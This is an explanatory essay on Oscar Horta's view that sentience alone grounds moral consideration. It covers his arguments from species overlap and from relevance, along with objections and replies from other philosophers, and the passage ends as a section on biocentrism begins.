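# Oscar Horta's argument that sentience alone grounds moral consideration

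## What Horta claims and the terms he uses

Oscar Horta is a Spanish moral philosopher who works on what humans owe to other animals. He holds that a being deserves moral consideration if, and only if, it is sentient, meaning that it can have positive or negative experiences. Pigs and newborn children therefore qualify, but sponges, which have no nervous system, do not. Horta uses the argument from species overlap to reject the usual grounds for favouring humans, and the argument from relevance to defend sentience as the criterion instead.

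Horta is a professor at the University of Santiago de Compostela, where he wrote his doctoral thesis (2007) on speciesism as a challenge to bioethics. Most of his definitions come from *What Is Speciesism?* (2010), which also contains short versions of both arguments. He later devoted a paper to each argument, *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* (2014) and *Moral Considerability and the Argument from Relevance* (2018). In *Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* (2017), he argues against using a term that most of his field takes for granted. His first book in English, *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), covers speciesism, the human use of animals and the suffering of animals in the wild. He is also an activist and co-founded the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics in 2012.

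### Who counts

To give a being moral consideration is to take its interests into account, for its own sake, when deciding how to act. A being that deserves this is morally considerable. A museum guard has a duty not to slash a painting, but he has it for the sake of the people who own the painting or like to look at it. Kant thought that our duties regarding animals were indirect in the same way. In a later overview of speciesism, Horta replies that anyone who protects animals only because humans benefit gives moral consideration only to humans.

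Horta uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as enjoyment and suffering. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane (2026) points out in *In defence of sentient rights* that outside philosophy the word covers any capacity to have sensations. Something could in principle have sensations without minding any of them (he suggests certain robots in science fiction), and it would then have no stake in how things went. Horta's definition requires experiences with valence, the philosophical term for an experience's positive or negative quality.

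Sentientism is the view that all and only sentient beings are morally considerable. It combines two claims, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is that sentience is sufficient for moral consideration, so a creature that can suffer counts even if it lacks intelligence, language or human parents. The second is that sentience is necessary, because a being with no capacity for experience has no interests we could take into account. Someone who thinks that all sentient beings count, and that trees do too, accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

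Disputes about animals mostly concern whether sentience is sufficient for moral consideration. The claim that it is necessary has awkward consequences in other cases, including for some humans, and Cochrane accepts them. On his view, a human embryo has no stake in its life, and neither does a person who has permanently lost all capacity for consciousness, so neither has fundamental rights. He thinks the interests of relatives and wider social values still restrict what anyone may do to such people. He also thinks fewer people are permanently unconscious than one might suppose, since most people in comas are only temporarily unconscious and brain scans suggest that some patients diagnosed as being in a permanent vegetative state still have experiences.

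Horta's criterion has at least five rivals:

- Species membership: being human is what matters, and no further reason is necessary. Horta places the philosophers Cora Diamond and Bernard Williams here.
- Cognitive capacities, such as language, complex reasoning or moral agency. Whoever requires these denies that sentience is sufficient.
- Relationships, such as bonds of sympathy or relations of power.
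- Being alive, which would bring in plants and sponges. Whoever holds this denies that sentience is necessary.
- Belonging to a species or an ecosystem, where the larger whole is what matters and the individual counts as a part of it.

Horta answers the last of these in the 2010 paper. A species cannot suffer or enjoy anything, just as the set of all triangles does not have three sides, so it has "interests" only as a figure of speech. Concern for a species can also conflict with the interests of its members, or of another species' members. Conservationists have defended killing ruddy ducks to stop them from mating with endangered white-headed ducks. Horta says that if we are concerned only with individuals, we have no reason to value a lynx above a common cat. But a person who values species for their own sake can reject that condition and reply that value need not depend on anyone's interests.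 Horta needs the argument from relevance to answer this reply.

### Speciesism, and whether it is wrong by definition

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970. Horta defines it as the unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment of beings that people do not classify as members of a certain species. By this definition, favouring dogs over pigs for no good reason is speciesist, although it does not involve favouring humans. Horta uses a separate word, "anthropocentrism", for the disadvantageous consideration or treatment of those who are not human, and he deliberately leaves "unjustified" out of that definition.

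Horta uses the word "speciesism" to cover even someone who ranks animals lower because they cannot reason. Ryder thought that, strictly speaking, the word should not cover this case. Horta replies that if appeals to capacities are excluded, appeals to relationships must be excluded too, and the word would then cover only discrimination based on species membership alone. He grants that there is a sound argument for that narrow definition, but he thinks it is outweighed by the fact that nobody uses "racism" or "sexism" so narrowly. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks down on other people because he thinks their culture less developed is still a racist, and a man who discriminates against women on the grounds that they are physically weaker is still a sexist. In the later overview, Horta adds that applying a stricter test to speciesism than to racism and sexism would itself be speciesist.

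Horta's definition of speciesism includes the word "unjustified", so it makes sense to ask whether a practice is speciesist, but not whether speciesism is justified. He draws a comparison with clinics that offer gynaecological care only to women, which is not sexist because they have a good reason. Similarly, putting human interests first would not be speciesist if there were an equally good reason for it.

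François Jaquet (2019), in *Is Speciesism Wrong by Definition?*, objects that this gets the concept wrong. He says that on Horta's account, there can be no more substantive debate about whether speciesism is justified than about whether murder is legal. Yet philosophers do debate whether speciesism is justified, and Jaquet concludes from their usage that "speciesism" is a purely descriptive term. He also thinks it should remain one, because of its role in philosophical and public argument and its analogy with racism. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), he holds that a good definition of speciesism has to match a good definition of racism. Horta would agree with that, so they really disagree about whether the word "racism" merely describes a pattern of treatment or already condemns it. Jaquet has some support from history, since the French journalist Gaston Méry, himself a racist,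 seems to have coined "racism" around 1892 as a name for his own views. But a word's origin does not settle what it means now, and most people today hear "racist" as a condemnation.

Horta's larger argument depends very little on whether he or Jaquet is right. He can use the term "anthropocentrism", which is already descriptive, and ask whether giving less weight to the interests of nonhumans is justified. Jaquet's objection would damage the argument only if Horta inferred from the label that favouring humans is wrong. Horta does not, and he says explicitly that people can accept his definition and still disagree about whether favouring humans is justified.

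### How much each interest counts

Sentientism is a view about which beings count morally, and it leaves open how much each one counts. Someone could accept it and still hold that humans count for more. Horta calls this a combined position because it joins sentience to species membership, and he thinks most people hold some version of it. He rejects it because he considers species membership an unjustified criterion, and combining it with a sound one does not justify it. He instead favors equal consideration, which means giving the same weight to equally important interests, whoever has them.

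Equal consideration does not mean identical treatment. Horta gives the example of two patients with equally grave conditions, one a liver disease and the other a coronary disease. It would be wrong to treat one properly and neglect the other, but absurd to give them the same treatment, and treating either one well requires knowing which disease they have. He uses the example against the philosopher Mary Midgley, who had argued that speciesism is unlike racism because one must know an animal's species to know how to treat it. Horta agrees that knowing an animal's species can help us work out what it needs, but he denies that its needs therefore matter less.

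In *¿Qué es el especismo?* (2020), a revised Spanish version of the 2010 paper, Horta concedes that the lack of a precise way to rank interests is a problem for any position on the subject, presumably including his own.

### Why Horta wants to drop "moral status"

Much of the literature puts these questions in terms of moral status. According to *Moral Status*, a bioethics chapter, persons have moral status, paintings and cars do not, and dogs and fetuses might. Many writers add levels, with full moral status at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats it as the commonsense view that infants and cognitively impaired humans have full status and most animals do not. Its survey suggests that no existing theory has fully explained why.

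In the 2017 paper, Horta argues that the concept of moral status distorts our thinking and that we should abandon it. His objection depends on what people mean by the term. Some identify a being's status with its interest in living or its capacity for well-being. Horta calls that arbitrary and irrelevant, presumably because so many decisions have nothing to do with either. If two animals have equally painful toothaches, it is hard to see why the one with more to lose by dying should get the painkiller. Others use "moral status" as a synonym for moral consideration, in a way that is compatible with equal consideration. Used this way, the term is trivial, and it is confusing because "moral consideration" already has that meaning.

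The remaining group uses "status" to give unequal weight to equal interests. This use is neither trivial nor arbitrary in the same way, so Horta argues instead that it has implausible implications. If humans had a higher status because cognitive capacities are so valuable, then exercising those capacities should take priority over our well-being, and a person in pain would have more reason to do difficult sums than to seek relief. He also warns of "status monsters", presumably beings so far above us in the relevant capacities that their interests would override ours, as ours now override those of animals. The phrase echoes Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

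This last part of the case seems the most open to dispute. A defender of unequal status could say that rationality gives a person's claims extra force without being something we ought to maximise, and the point about difficult sums would then fail. The worry about status monsters is harder to avoid, because anyone who lets status rise with capacity has to explain why it should stop rising at the human level.

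### Do degrees of sentience mean degrees of consideration?

If sentience is what matters, and some beings are more sentient than others, perhaps the more sentient beings should count for more. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel raises this objection to theories that ground rights in sentience in *More Equal than Others* (2024), and Cochrane replies to him. Fasel compares sentience to a dimmer switch. Cochrane uses the example of a goldfish and a gorilla, which both have experiences, though the gorilla's are probably richer. If rights are based on sentience, it seems the gorilla should have weightier rights than the goldfish, and humans with richer experiences should have weightier rights than other humans.

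Cochrane answers by separating the capacity for experience from the kinds of experience a creature has. The kinds vary enormously, but he argues that an individual either has the capacity or lacks it, just as even a dim light is either on or off. We may not know whether insects have the capacity, but that uncertainty does not make it a matter of degree.

Intensity is more difficult, since sentient beings can still differ in how sentient they are. Cochrane argues that a property can ground equal worth even when some have more of it than others. On his view, worth is grounded in being a subject with a perspective of one's own, and he cites the philosopher George Sher for the idea that a half-awake person is no less complete a subject than a very alert genius. This is coherent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that having more of a good-making property gives a being more worth. Cochrane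 seems to see this, because he adds that even if sentience does come in degrees, we could set a threshold and treat everyone above it as equals. He argues that a threshold is easier to set for sentience, which is a single capacity, than for moral personhood, which is a cluster of them. That may be so, but he does not specify the type, intensity and duration of the qualifying interests, so setting the threshold could still involve some arbitrary choices.

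Horta needs less than Cochrane, who defends equal fundamental legal rights. Equal consideration requires only equal weight for equally important interests, so differences in sentience affect what is at stake for each being. If an injury hurts a gorilla twice as much as it hurts a goldfish, relieving the gorilla's pain matters more. Cochrane says something similar about death: a gorilla's interest in continued life will often be stronger than a goldfish's, since the gorilla can look further ahead and make plans. In practice this can look a lot like a hierarchy, but Horta cannot put the gorilla first when the two pains are equally bad, as someone who believes in levels of status could.

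### The job of each argument

Horta's two arguments have different targets. The argument from species overlap is aimed at people who defend anthropocentrism by citing a capacity or relationship that we can check for. He argues that no such feature belongs to all humans and only to humans. This argument does not tell us which criterion to adopt. It also does not apply to people who say that humans matter more by definition, or who appeal to something nobody could verify, such as a privileged link to a deity. Horta dismisses these positions separately, for assuming what they set out to prove.

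Horta writes in the Spanish version that he intends the argument from relevance to refute every defence of anthropocentrism, including question-begging ones. He also draws his positive criterion from it, that consideration should depend on whatever makes a being able to receive benefits and harms. He acknowledges that the argument works only if one accepts that moral relevance should depend on what is relevant to benefit and harm, and he expects most people to accept this. The claim that sentience is necessary for moral consideration rests on this argument alone, because species overlap is a fact about humans and other animals and has no bearing on whether a tree counts.

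## The argument from species overlap and what it rules out

Horta says that a feature such as the ability to reason or care about one another can justify anthropocentrism, the view that humans come first, only if the feature is morally relevant and all humans and only humans have it. The argument from species overlap concerns only the second requirement. Porphyry made the observation behind the argument in the third century, and Hume and Bentham made it again in the eighteenth.

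Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* lays out the reasoning in three steps, which come to this:

1. We may deny full moral consideration to those who lack certain intellectual capacities or special relationships.
2. Some humans lack them.
3. So we may deny those humans full moral consideration.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to deny. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to give up the first premise, and with it this reason for giving animals less consideration. The only alternative is to accept that some humans are excluded too.

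### Four individuals and four criteria

Take a healthy adult with a family, an infant whose parents love her, an eight-year-old orphan with no close ties to anyone, and a pig on a farm.

| | Has language | Is a moral agent | Has someone who cares about them | Has the power to deter mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | No | No | Yes | No |
| Orphan | Yes | In part | No | No |
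| Pig | No | No | No | No |

Each criterion leaves out at least one human. The infant does no better than the pig on language, moral agency or power, and the orphan does no better than the pig on affection or power. If a family took the pig in and grew fond of her, she would do better than the orphan on affection.

A criterion weakened to include more humans will also include other animals. For example, requiring only the ability to communicate distress, instead of language, would include infants, but it would also include pigs.

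Someone might instead combine the criteria, so that either language or affection is enough. The infant then qualifies through her parents' affection and the orphan through his speech. In *Speciesism*, Horta answers combined views by assessing each component separately. That seems too quick here, since two criteria together can cover more humans than either covers alone. But he also mentions orphaned babies with nobody to look after them. They are a counterexample to this combination, which would exclude them because they have neither language nor anyone's affection, but would include a much-loved pig.

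### Relationships, and the name "marginal cases"

In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, Horta argues that the argument works against appeals to relationships as well as appeals to capacities, so it applies much more widely than philosophers had thought. People who can't defend their view by appealing to capacities often appeal to relationships instead, saying that babies may not be clever but are still ours. Horta argues that this fails for the same reason, since human relationships vary as much as human abilities do. Animal Ethics gives the examples of orphans and elderly people whom nobody loves, and of enslaved people, who have no power over those who mistreat them.

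According to Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, a summary of the 2014 paper, Horta partly blames the oversight on the argument's usual name, "the argument from marginal cases". "Marginal" could refer to humans who lack typical human traits, who have unusual genes, or who fail the proposed criterion, and he considers it a bad description in every case. In the 2010 paper, Horta objected that the word suggests humanity has a centre and margins. Humans who cannot reason are just as human as those who can, and the argument would have no force if they weren't.

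Jan Narveson, who defends favouring humans, coined the older name, "the argument from marginal cases", in 1977. Dombrowski (2022) uses the newer name in *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality*, although his 1997 book on the subject has "marginal cases" in its subtitle. In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba agree with Horta that the argument covers relationships but keep the older name because more people recognise it.

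### Protecting the excluded humans indirectly

Few philosophers who exclude animals for lacking reason want to say that we may do as we like with infants. Some accept that infants fail the criterion and look for another reason to protect them. Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies*, examines these attempts to give the excluded humans "honorary" consideration. Most of them have roughly the same structure, where P is the capacity that supposedly matters:

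1. We may deny moral consideration to beings that lack P.
2. Animals lack P, and so do some humans.
3. Disregarding animals does not harm the humans who have P.
4. Disregarding humans who lack P does harm, or could harm, the humans who have it.
5. So we may disregard animals, but not humans.

Narveson defends the fourth step by appealing to sentimental interest, since he thinks it virtually certain that somebody will care about each of the excluded humans. Leslie Francis and Richard Norman similarly say that killing a baby would cause other people great suffering, which they regard as an indirect but extremely powerful reason against it. Horta replies that many people are also attached to animals, so anyone who relies on the fourth step has trouble with the third. And some children have nobody who cares about them, or have parents who want to exploit them. Francis and Norman concede that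 the usual indirect reasons would not protect a baby nobody was yet attached to, though they doubt such a case would arise.

Horta finds a similar idea in John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to without knowing their own place in society. Rawls supposed that each of these people would care about someone in the next generation, which would extend protection to descendants whatever their cognitive capacities. Horta objects that this protection depends on a fact about human psychology and would disappear if that fact changed. He also imagines a case in which nobody in Rawls's agreement need care about certain children. Someone conceives them using eggs and sperm from donors who never learn of them, and raises them as slaves or living organ banks.

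Peter Carruthers, who holds that only rational agents have rights, makes a slippery slope argument for protecting all humans. He argues that no sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, or an ordinary old person from a severely senile one, so if we denied rights to humans who are not rational agents, we might commit barbarities against some who are. Horta answers that we can often tell the difference, since nobody mistakes a newborn for a rational agent. The argument would also stop protecting humans who are not rational agents if we learned to measure everyone's abilities accurately, and Horta cites David DeGrazia's view that using cognitively disabled humans as resources would be wrong even then. Carruthers could say that laws need simple rules, and that "all humans" is simpler than any test of rationality. That is a fair point about laws, but it bases an infant's protection on administrative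 convenience.

In a separate argument from social stability, Carruthers claims that many people would be psychologically unable to comply with a rule that let others use infants as resources, and that the resulting unrest could harm rational agents. Horta thinks Carruthers is inconsistent because he works hard to talk people out of their concern for animals but makes no such effort with their concern for nonrational humans. Horta adds that slavery supported the social order of ancient Athens, yet most of us condemn it.

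Another argument, from future adulthood, covers only children. On this argument, mistreating a child matters because the adult she becomes will suffer for it, and that adult will have P. Horta imagines torturing a baby in a way that leaves no injury, memory or trauma. The adult loses nothing, so by this argument the torture would not matter. He says the case counts even if it could never happen, because a moral theory should give a satisfactory answer about any logically possible case. The argument also gives us no reason to consider a child who will die of a congenital illness before growing up, and on one version it protects embryos as strongly as children.

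Torbjörn Tännsjö appeals to self-protection instead. Any of us might lose our mental capacities, and we would live in fear if this meant losing our moral protection. Horta notes that this leaves out people who never had those capacities. The argument also relies on the idea that a being can have interests without being a rational agent, because someone who fears mistreatment in advanced dementia must think that things could still go badly for them at that point.

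Horta generally objects that these replies are ad hoc. Their defenders start with a criterion that excludes some humans, then add a clause to include them. If there is a reason to include someone, he says, that reason should have been part of the theory from the start. This objection seems too strong. A philosopher who thinks that all duties come from the interests of rational agents should expect there to be indirect duties, and need not have added them just to include babies.

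I think Horta is more convincing when he says that these humans should receive consideration in their own right. Narveson writes that they are not "charter members of the moral club", so any status they have is granted by those who are. But most of us think that torturing a baby wrongs the baby, whatever it also does to the relatives.

### Accepting that some humans count for less

R. G. Frey takes the other option. He holds that beings with greater cognitive capacities have richer experiences, which makes their interests more significant. He thinks this can justify using beings with less rich lives, including humans. Frey saw that he would need some reason to rank every human life above every animal life, however poor the human's life and however rich the animal's. He wrote, "I have and know of nothing with which to satisfy this need."

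Horta grants that Frey is entirely consistent, so the argument from species overlap cannot refute him and can only make clear what his criterion implies. For everyone else, the argument's force comes from the conviction that all humans must count, and Horta relies on the fact that nearly everyone who defends favouring humans shares that conviction.

Animal Ethics also argues that if greater intelligence earns more consideration, Einstein's interests should count for more than most people's. A defender of the intelligence criterion could avoid this by setting a threshold and giving equal consideration to everyone above it. But a threshold low enough to include newborn infants would seem to include pigs too.

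### What a being could have been

Carl Cohen tries to save the appeal to reason by applying it to kinds of being. Humans are the kind of being that can make moral judgments, he says, so a human who cannot make them still has rights. A New York court used similar reasoning in 2014 when it refused to give a chimpanzee the right to freedom from unlawful detention, holding that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. It acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear them than others, but said that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". Bauer and Svolba, who discuss the decision, find this kind of argument arbitrary because nobody has explained why status should depend on the kind rather than the individual.

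Shelly Kagan offers a more elaborate answer. He thinks that animals count but have a lower moral status than people, and that an individual's status depends partly on what she could have been. Lloyd (2021) explains this view in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*. A woman with brain damage from a car accident would have been rational and self-aware without the accident, so her status stays close to that of other humans. The same goes for someone with a genetic condition, if she could have had a slightly different genome. A dog could have been rational only in a world very unlike ours, so this possibility adds little to its status. Kagan accounts for the status of infants separately, by appealing to what they can become.

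Kagan's theory matches common opinion about disabled humans, but Lloyd asks why unrealised possibilities should matter at all. The most promising answer he knows of is that bad luck should not deprive someone of their status. He then compares two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but that hardly gives her a stronger claim to help.

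Lloyd also imagines Romulus, a dog born with human intelligence through a genetic fluke. Kagan would give Romulus a high status, so he needs to explain why good luck can raise a being's status if bad luck cannot drastically lower it.

Kagan treats what a being could have been as a matter of degree. Lloyd also considers an all-or-nothing version, using a therapy that makes puppies more intelligent. On that version, as more dogs received the therapy, a slight increase in uptake would at some point have to raise the status of every untreated dog suddenly. Kagan could drop the appeal to luck and say that what a being could have been simply matters. Lloyd's cases do not rule this out, but the theory would then fit our opinions about disabled humans without explaining them.

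### Recognition in a social contract

Bauer and Svolba reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They imagine self-interested people choosing principles of justice without knowing what their own lives will be like. These people will want to protect anyone whose life could have been theirs. Bauer and Svolba use the term "recognition" for seeing that another's life could have been one's own. We can do this by imagining living that life, as we can with an Egyptian pharaoh's, or just by realising that we could have been in that person's position if things had gone differently.

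Bauer and Svolba think we cannot imagine being a cat, because we end up picturing a rational mind in a cat's body. They admit that we cannot imagine being a nonrational human either, but argue that a car crash or a small change in our chromosomes could have made us one, while nothing similar could have made us a cat. They conclude that the contract gives rights to all humans, and to any animals that turn out to be rational, but not to other animals. They limit this conclusion to justice, and accept that the capacity to suffer grounds serious moral duties to animals.

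Bauer and Svolba assume that the self is essentially rational and that a contract can be a source of moral status. They defend neither assumption, saying only that their argument is aimed at philosophers who ground our special status in rationality, and that these philosophers are the most likely to accept the first assumption. The contractors' self-interest also raises a problem. If they fear what might happen to them as nonrational humans, they must think that a nonrational being can fare badly, as Tännsjö's argument requires. It is then unclear why only beings they might have become should be protected. Mark Rowlands argues that the contractors could also worry about being animals. Bauer and Svolba reply that this thought is probably incoherent, so their case depends heavily on what a person can coherently suppose about herself.

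### Do relationships matter after all?

Many philosophers who use the argument from species overlap accept moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. Jeff McMahan grants that parents have special reasons to care for their own children, but these reasons apply only to the parents. Moral status gives reasons to everyone, and he thinks only a being's intrinsic properties can give such reasons.

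In *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, Delon (2015) objects that individualists assume this last claim without arguing for it. Race and popularity are bad grounds for moral status, but it does not follow that all relational properties are. A painting by Vermeer is valuable partly because of its rarity and history, and this gives everyone a reason not to destroy it. Delon thinks an animal's vulnerability can likewise affect what we owe it. *Against Moral Individualism* makes the related argument that the standard ways of separating reasons for everyone from reasons for particular people do not exclude relationships from the first group.

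This is a problem for anyone who dismisses relationships without argument. It affects Horta's version less, because he asks which individuals actually have the relationship. Delon's examples also do little to support anthropocentrism, since a rescued cat can be as dependent as a child.

### Criteria beyond the argument's reach

One relationship, having human parents, does seem to distinguish humans from other animals. We can check for it, and in ordinary circumstances all humans and only humans have it. Horta would presumably say that this is species membership under another name. He limits the argument to criteria that are not true of humans by definition, and says that definitional criteria assume what they are supposed to show.

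Horta (2007), in *Método y justificación en ética*, also rejects the method of the legal scholar Richard Posner. On Horta's reading, Posner lets intuitions about particular cases settle the matter without any general principle. Someone could still reply that the priority of humans is a basic moral truth and that every view has to start somewhere. Calling this circular won't persuade them, so Horta needs an independent reason to think species is the wrong place to start.

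Horta makes the same charge of circularity against criteria that nobody can verify, such as a superior status or a privileged link to a deity. The charge seems slightly misplaced here, because "humans have a special link to God" is a different claim from "humans matter more", and inferring the second from the first need not be circular. The problem with this criterion is that we cannot check whether all humans have the link, or whether pigs lack it.

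The argument also depends on facts that could change. If every nonrational human died tomorrow, the argument would no longer work against the appeal to reason, although nothing about pigs would have changed. Jaquet, in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, avoids this by relying instead on the principle that a feature can justify discrimination only on the basis of that same feature. If rationality matters, it could justify treating beings worse for being nonrational, but not for being nonhuman.

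The argument also does not establish that sentience is the right criterion. A sentience criterion excludes some humans too, including infants born without a cerebrum, who Lloyd says cannot be conscious. He accepts that these infants have no moral standing, and thinks the intuition that they do is weaker and less common than the same intuition about severely disabled humans who can still feel. Defenders of sentience therefore cannot reject a rival criterion merely because it excludes some humans. They have to say which exclusions are unacceptable and why.

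According to Faunalytics, Horta ends the 2014 paper by suggesting that humans who can suffer or fare well should count because of how others could harm them. This claim about harm does not follow from the overlap between species. The infant, the orphan and the pig are all sentient, but they are also all alive, and the overlap argument does not establish which of these facts matters.

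## The argument from relevance and how it reaches sentience

Horta uses the argument from relevance to explain why it matters that the infant, the orphan and the pig are sentient and not merely alive.

*The argument from relevance*, an unsigned text from Animal Ethics, the organisation Horta co-founded, divides the reasoning into six steps and uses "respect" to mean moral consideration.

1. We should base our decisions on what is relevant to their effects.
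2. Respecting someone means taking into account how our decisions could harm or benefit them, and trying to benefit them.
3. What is relevant to being harmed or benefited is the capacity to be harmed or benefited.
4. So we should respect those who can be harmed or benefited.
5. Sentient beings are the ones who can be harmed or benefited.
6. So we should respect sentient beings.

To support the first step, Animal Ethics imagines a government that gives driving licences to the unemployed and unemployment benefits to people who can drive. This would be absurd, because being out of work has nothing to do with driving. Animal Ethics thinks it is just as absurd to make respect depend on intelligence or friendship. These affect some of the ways a being can be harmed, since only someone with friends can suffer from losing them, but a being with no friends and little intelligence can still be harmed.

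Animal Ethics' *Wild animal suffering video course* applies the same idea to the view that only those capable of giving moral consideration should receive it. A hospital hiring a doctor should consider the candidates' medical knowledge. But a doctor who refused to treat a sick orphan because the child had no medical degree would make a ridiculous mistake.

### The principle behind the first step

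In a 2008 Spanish article, Horta defended the principle behind the first step. He begins with a similar example, in which being seriously ill is a reason for a hospital to admit him but not for the local athletics team to do so. If he can jump seven metres, the team should be interested, but that is no reason for the hospital to admit him.

Horta draws a general principle, R1, from such cases: what is morally relevant should depend on what is relevant as a matter of fact. R1 is a test for criteria of moral consideration, not a criterion itself. He then applies it to decisions that could harm or benefit someone, which gives him R2. Under R2, a justified distinction between individuals in those decisions must rest on whatever makes an individual able to be harmed or benefited.

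Horta offers R1 as a postulate that we can accept or decline, and does not derive it from any fact. This is his reply to the objection that the argument derives an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy. If we accept R1, facts about who can be harmed determine whom we should consider, but those facts alone would not commit us to anything. He therefore thinks that people can accept R1 whether or not they believe in objective moral truths. He grants that nobody can prove we must accept it, but he thinks the alternative is to choose criteria arbitrarily, which leaves people badly placed to answer reasoned criticism.

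Rejecting R1 may be easier to defend than Horta suggests. Someone who thinks humans come first because they are human can agree that moral distinctions need relevant grounds, and add that being human is one. They reject only Horta's account of what makes a ground relevant. They may be wrong, but their position is not the same as giving driving licences to the unemployed, because we all know what driving licences are for, whereas the purpose of moral consideration is part of the dispute.

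R2 also seems too strong if taken literally. A prison sentence harms whoever receives it, and a judge rightly distinguishes the guilty from the innocent, even though guilt has no bearing on whether someone can be harmed. Horta could reply that a guilty person's suffering still counts, which is why a cruel sentence is wrong, and that R2 is about whose interests count at all. This seems right, but then R2 does not settle how much weight each interest should get.

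Wei Benqun, a philosopher at Renmin University of China, challenged Horta on this point at a public event in August 2025. According to the Berggruen Institute's *A Reflection on Speciesism* (2025), Wei argued that we must feed a starving child before a starving dog, even if they suffer equally. He said the child's hunger is more urgent because we value the capacities that make morality possible, such as acting on reasons and taking responsibility. Horta answered that animals of different species who suffer equally should receive equal consideration, which mostly restates his view.

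The medical example suggests a better reply. Medicine would not exist without people who can practise it, but this does not make a doctor's broken leg more urgent than a patient's. Still, Wei can accept all six steps and keep his objection, because he can agree that the dog counts. To reach equal consideration, Horta has to apply R1 again and say that the only thing relevant to how much a harm counts is how bad it is for the one who suffers it.

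### Harm, value and wrongness

In the 2018 paper, Horta uses different terms. Faunalytics' *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, a summary of that paper, explains that moral relevance concerns what is right or wrong, while value relevance concerns who can receive something good or bad and what an action would bring them. A dog can feel pain, so she can receive something bad, and hitting her would bring it about.

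According to the summary, Horta accepts that moral relevance does not always follow value relevance closely. Hitting the dog is wrong because it hurts her, so the connection there is direct. It is indirect when someone refuses to torture one individual even though the torture would save several others. There is no connection when people think an action is wrong although it harms nobody, as they sometimes do.

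The torture case helps Horta because it suggests that his criterion does not depend on adding up harms and benefits. A person who believes in a right not to be tortured can refuse to torture anyone, however the harms and benefits add up, but that right still protects someone who can be harmed. Horta made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that we can describe what is at stake in terms of interests, rights or virtues.

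Harmless wrongs pose a harder problem for Horta. If some moral reasons have nothing to do with harm, a critic can ask why our reasons to favour humans could not be among them. Horta's best answer is probably that moral consideration means taking a being's interests into account, so it concerns harm and benefit by definition. This answer makes the second step of the argument very hard to deny, but it also narrows the conclusion. Someone who values an ancient forest for its own sake could agree that it has no interests, and so is not morally considerable in Horta's sense, but still think it wrong to cut it down. Animal Ethics presents the argument as a refutation of people who value species or ecosystems for their own sake, but the argument seems to show only that they need a different kind of reason from the one we have for helping a pig.

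### What can be good or bad for someone

The fifth step is that sentient beings are the ones who can be harmed or benefited. Whether that is true depends on what makes a life go well or badly. Faunalytics reports that the 2018 paper covers three kinds of theory, in which wellbeing consists of good experiences, satisfied preferences, or certain things that are good for us whatever we think of them.

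If wellbeing consists only of experiences, the fifth step is easy to defend. In that case, a being can be harmed or benefited if and only if it can have positive or negative experiences.

Preference theories allow for harms that nobody feels. Animal Ethics' *Dispelling common misconceptions about sentience-centered ethics* (2025) discusses a person who is assaulted while unconscious, never finds out, and has no worse experiences as a result. It says that the assault may still harm her by violating her preferences, and that only sentient beings have preferences. On this view, a victim must be able to have experiences, even if she does not experience the harm. But the claim that only sentient beings have preferences needs defending, because if a preference is just an internal state that steers behaviour towards a goal, it is not obvious that having one requires any feeling.

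The third kind of theory poses the biggest problem for the argument. Its list of goods usually includes knowledge and achievement, which, as van der Deijl (2025) notes in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, do not seem to require consciousness. A computer seems able to have knowledge, and a robot could beat the best human Go player. If knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them, perhaps they are good for the machine. A defender of the sentience criterion could reply that they benefit only those who can enjoy or care about them, but this is a further claim about wellbeing, which many who hold this kind of theory would reject.

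All three kinds of theory can accept that sentience is sufficient. A pig in pain is having a bad experience, and presumably she wants it to stop. Most lists of objective goods and bads also include pleasure and suffering. In a note to the 2010 paper, Horta says someone could hold that suffering is not bad for anyone, which might leave animals out, but he finds such a theory hardly acceptable.

Bernstein (1998) reaches a similar result in *On moral considerability*. He defends "experientialism", the view that conscious experience is necessary and sufficient for moral standing, against a desire theory and against perfectionism, the view that a being's good lies in developing the qualities of its kind. But he argues that animals would count morally even if one of these rivals were correct. Horta sees a parallel between his own principle and Bernstein's maxim that any individual who can be morally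 considered ought to be.

### What the six steps leave out

The conclusion, in the sixth step, is that we should respect sentient beings. As written, it makes sentience sufficient for moral consideration but not necessary, because it does not limit respect to sentient beings.

Horta needs two more premises to show that sentience is necessary: only sentient beings can have wellbeing, and only beings that can have wellbeing can have moral status. Delon states both premises in *Agential value* while challenging sentientism.

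Horta's definition of moral consideration supports the premise that a being must be capable of wellbeing to have moral status, because we cannot take a being's interests into account if nothing could be good or bad for it. Mogensen (2025) rejects this premise in *Once More, Without Feeling*, arguing that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no wellbeing.

The premise about wellbeing is harder to establish. The video course comes closer to it than the six steps do, since it says that sentience is what makes someone capable of being harmed or benefited. Horta has sometimes put the point more cautiously. The Berggruen Institute's report, which he proofread, reports him as saying that the capacity for harm or benefit depends on sentience "in most cases". If he meant that literally, he would be giving up the claim that sentience is necessary, but the phrase may just be a loose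 summary.

### Trees, bacteria and permanent unconsciousness

Biocentrists think all living things are morally considerable, whether or not they can feel anything. Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and doctor, held that every living thing has a will to live. The philosopher Robin Attfield makes the more modest claim that every living thing has a good of its own.

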